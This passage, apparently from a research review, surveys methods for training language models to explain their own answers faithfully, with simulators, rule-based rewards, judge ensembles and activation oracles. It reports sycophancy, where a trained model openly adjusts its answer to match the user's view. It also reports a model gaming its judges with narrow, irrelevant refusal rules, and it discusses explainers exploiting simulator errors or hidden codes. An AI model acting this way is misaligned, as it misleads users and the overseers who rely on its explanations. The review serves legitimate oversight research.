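Hase and Potts turned this kind of test into a training method. They add a cue to a two-option question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B. The model writes out its reasoning and answers, and a simulator predicts what the model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly. The model is then trained to be more likely to write the successful versions and less likely to write the misleading ones.

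In one test question, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last donut. The question ends with the user's opinion that she wasn't, which changes the model's answer to "no". Before training, the model mentioned the opinion in its reasoning but then defended "no" on the merits. After training, it first argued for "yes", then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

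On the sentence pairs, the simulator went from recognising 12% of influenced answers to recognising 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The improvement carried over to cues that the researchers had kept out of training and to new subjects. A smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions gained 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions, measured by a 100-point score that combines recognised cases with false alarms.

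Other tests showed much less progress:

- On cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the combined score rose only from 53 to 57. On cues in favour of an option, the same model went from 34 to 72.
- On more varied changes to the question, written by a language model, the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of four datasets, the gain came from more predictable answers, not from better reasoning.
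- Training on cues did not help with the varied questions, or the reverse.

The models seem to have learned to admit that they followed a suggestion, which is useful but much narrower than learning to explain themselves.

The simulator stays fixed throughout, so it can't develop a convention together with the explainer. The explainer can still exploit the simulator's errors, and the main results use the same simulator for training and scoring. But the new reasoning names the cue in plain English, so a hidden code is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

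The reward could also change the model's behaviour. An explanation helps the simulator most when a cue has changed the answer, so giving those cases more weight encourages the model to follow cues as well as to report doing so. Hase and Potts chose a weight that kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant.

When training penalises certain content in a model's reasoning instead of rewarding informative reasoning, the wording can change while the reasoning plays the same role in the answer. However, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models do not readily learn to disguise the reasoning they use to reach an answer as text about something else.

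#### Mentioning a factor only when it mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, replaced the simulator with a simple rule. They insert a word or an opinion into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, "Jordan stayed late at the office" might become "Jordan secretly stayed late", which could change the inferred motive from helpfulness to taking credit. The explanation earns a reward if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that didn't.

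The researchers measured the correlation between mentioning an insertion and being influenced by it, using data where half of the insertions mattered. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would get a correlation of zero. For inserted words, reinforcement learning raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The gains held on new datasets but mostly didn't transfer between words and opinions, except that Llama reached 0.18 on opinions after training on words.

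In a separate experiment, the researchers used supervised learning to train the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen. But this training did not teach the models to disclose the influence when explaining an answer, and they often wrote that the word made no difference.

These results call for caution. The check for mentions only looks for forms of the inserted word, so an explanation that denied the word's influence would still count as mentioning it. The researchers also labelled which insertions mattered before training began, and they warn that part of the gain may come from the models' answers moving towards those labels. For inserted opinions, the paper gives the same two correlations, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training. This may be a reporting error, so the results for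 inserted words are safer to rely on.

#### A test with a different reader

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe, in two or three sentences, which requests of a certain kind it would refuse. The reward came from eight differently prompted copies of the original Llama, which were not themselves trained. These copies judged whether the model's actual responses followed its stated rule.

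Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or answer if the rule was accurate. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests that its rules implied it would refuse. After training on explanations alone, it refused 92% of them and still answered 99% of the requests it was supposed to answer. The gain therefore did not depend on a convention that only the training judges could read.

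However, the published examples show that the model sometimes gained consistency by making its rules less relevant. One user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over priorities, and the model wrote it both before and after training. The model's original rule for requests about AI identity and control prohibited statements about its inner workings and biases, and none of the eight judges found the response consistent with that rule. After training, the rule for the same category prohibited instructions for credit-card hacking and descriptions of suicide methods, and all eight judges found the response consistent.

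The new rule may be true, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how the model handles requests for AI control. Rules like this also make Gemini's test easier, because they lead it to write requests that almost any safety-trained model would refuse. For example, when one rule prohibited instructions for identity theft, Gemini asked how to get someone's Social Security number.

Another test avoids this problem by using 400 borderline requests that Gemini wrote without seeing the rules. Gemini then predicted the model's response to each request, with and without the relevant rule. The score was

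$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the rule}-\text{accuracy without it}}{1-\text{accuracy without it}}$$

The score rose from −0.09 to 0.81, so the trained rules removed 81% of the errors that Gemini made without them. This is strong evidence that the rules became more predictive, but a narrow rule could also score well. If the model answers most borderline requests, Gemini can correctly predict most of those answers from a rule that bans only extreme requests.

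In earlier attempts, the rule for every category was often just "be safe", which fits almost any response. Pres and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for specific criteria and using judges with conflicting moral views, who would be less likely to agree about a vague rule.

### Explanations with answers that researchers can check

Researchers can reward explanations without using a reader if they can calculate how well each explanation fits. In another experiment, Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias. They then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own flips. If it produces 70 heads in 100 flips, stating a 70% chance of heads scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or about −0.61, while stating 50% scores −0.69. The model can't improve its score by changing its wording. On ten coins left out of the reward training, the fit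 between stated and actual biases (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true biases of the other coins reached 0.62.

Li and colleagues instead determined the correct explanations before training, by running experiments on a target model and recording the results. They then trained an explainer to predict those results. In the hint test, the explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the new answer would be. In a second test, the researchers replaced an internal activation and the explainer had to predict the effect. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole result right for Qwen3-8B.

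| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

This kind of training does not reward the explainer for using a private code, because no second network adapts to its wording. An invented detail only makes the explainer's output differ from the recorded result.

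Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead over Llama to Qwen's privileged access to its own internal workings. A simpler explanation for the hint test may be that a copy of the target can answer the question as if the hint weren't there, and its answer will often match the target's. In a related test on describing internal features, Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's features about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, so similarity to the target may matter more than being the same model.

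The explainers also handled some material they hadn't trained on. After learning to describe single features, Llama 3.1 8B could describe whole activations, and its descriptions fitted better than ones copied from the most similar feature in the training data. But the explainer can only learn what the original experiments measure, including their errors. It is also a separately trained copy of the target, so it describes the target as it was before that training. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

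Activation oracles extend this approach to open-ended questions. Anthropic trained them on questions with known answers, such as whether a text was positive or which words came before or after an activation. It then tested them on models with secrets, including one that gave hints about a word it had learned never to reveal. The oracle received an activation from this model and the question "What is the secret word?" On three of four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, although they had never trained on activations from the models with secrets.

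Training an oracle on questions with known answers doesn't guarantee that it will answer new questions accurately. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess users' backgrounds could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's belief. It could also make up a plausible answer.
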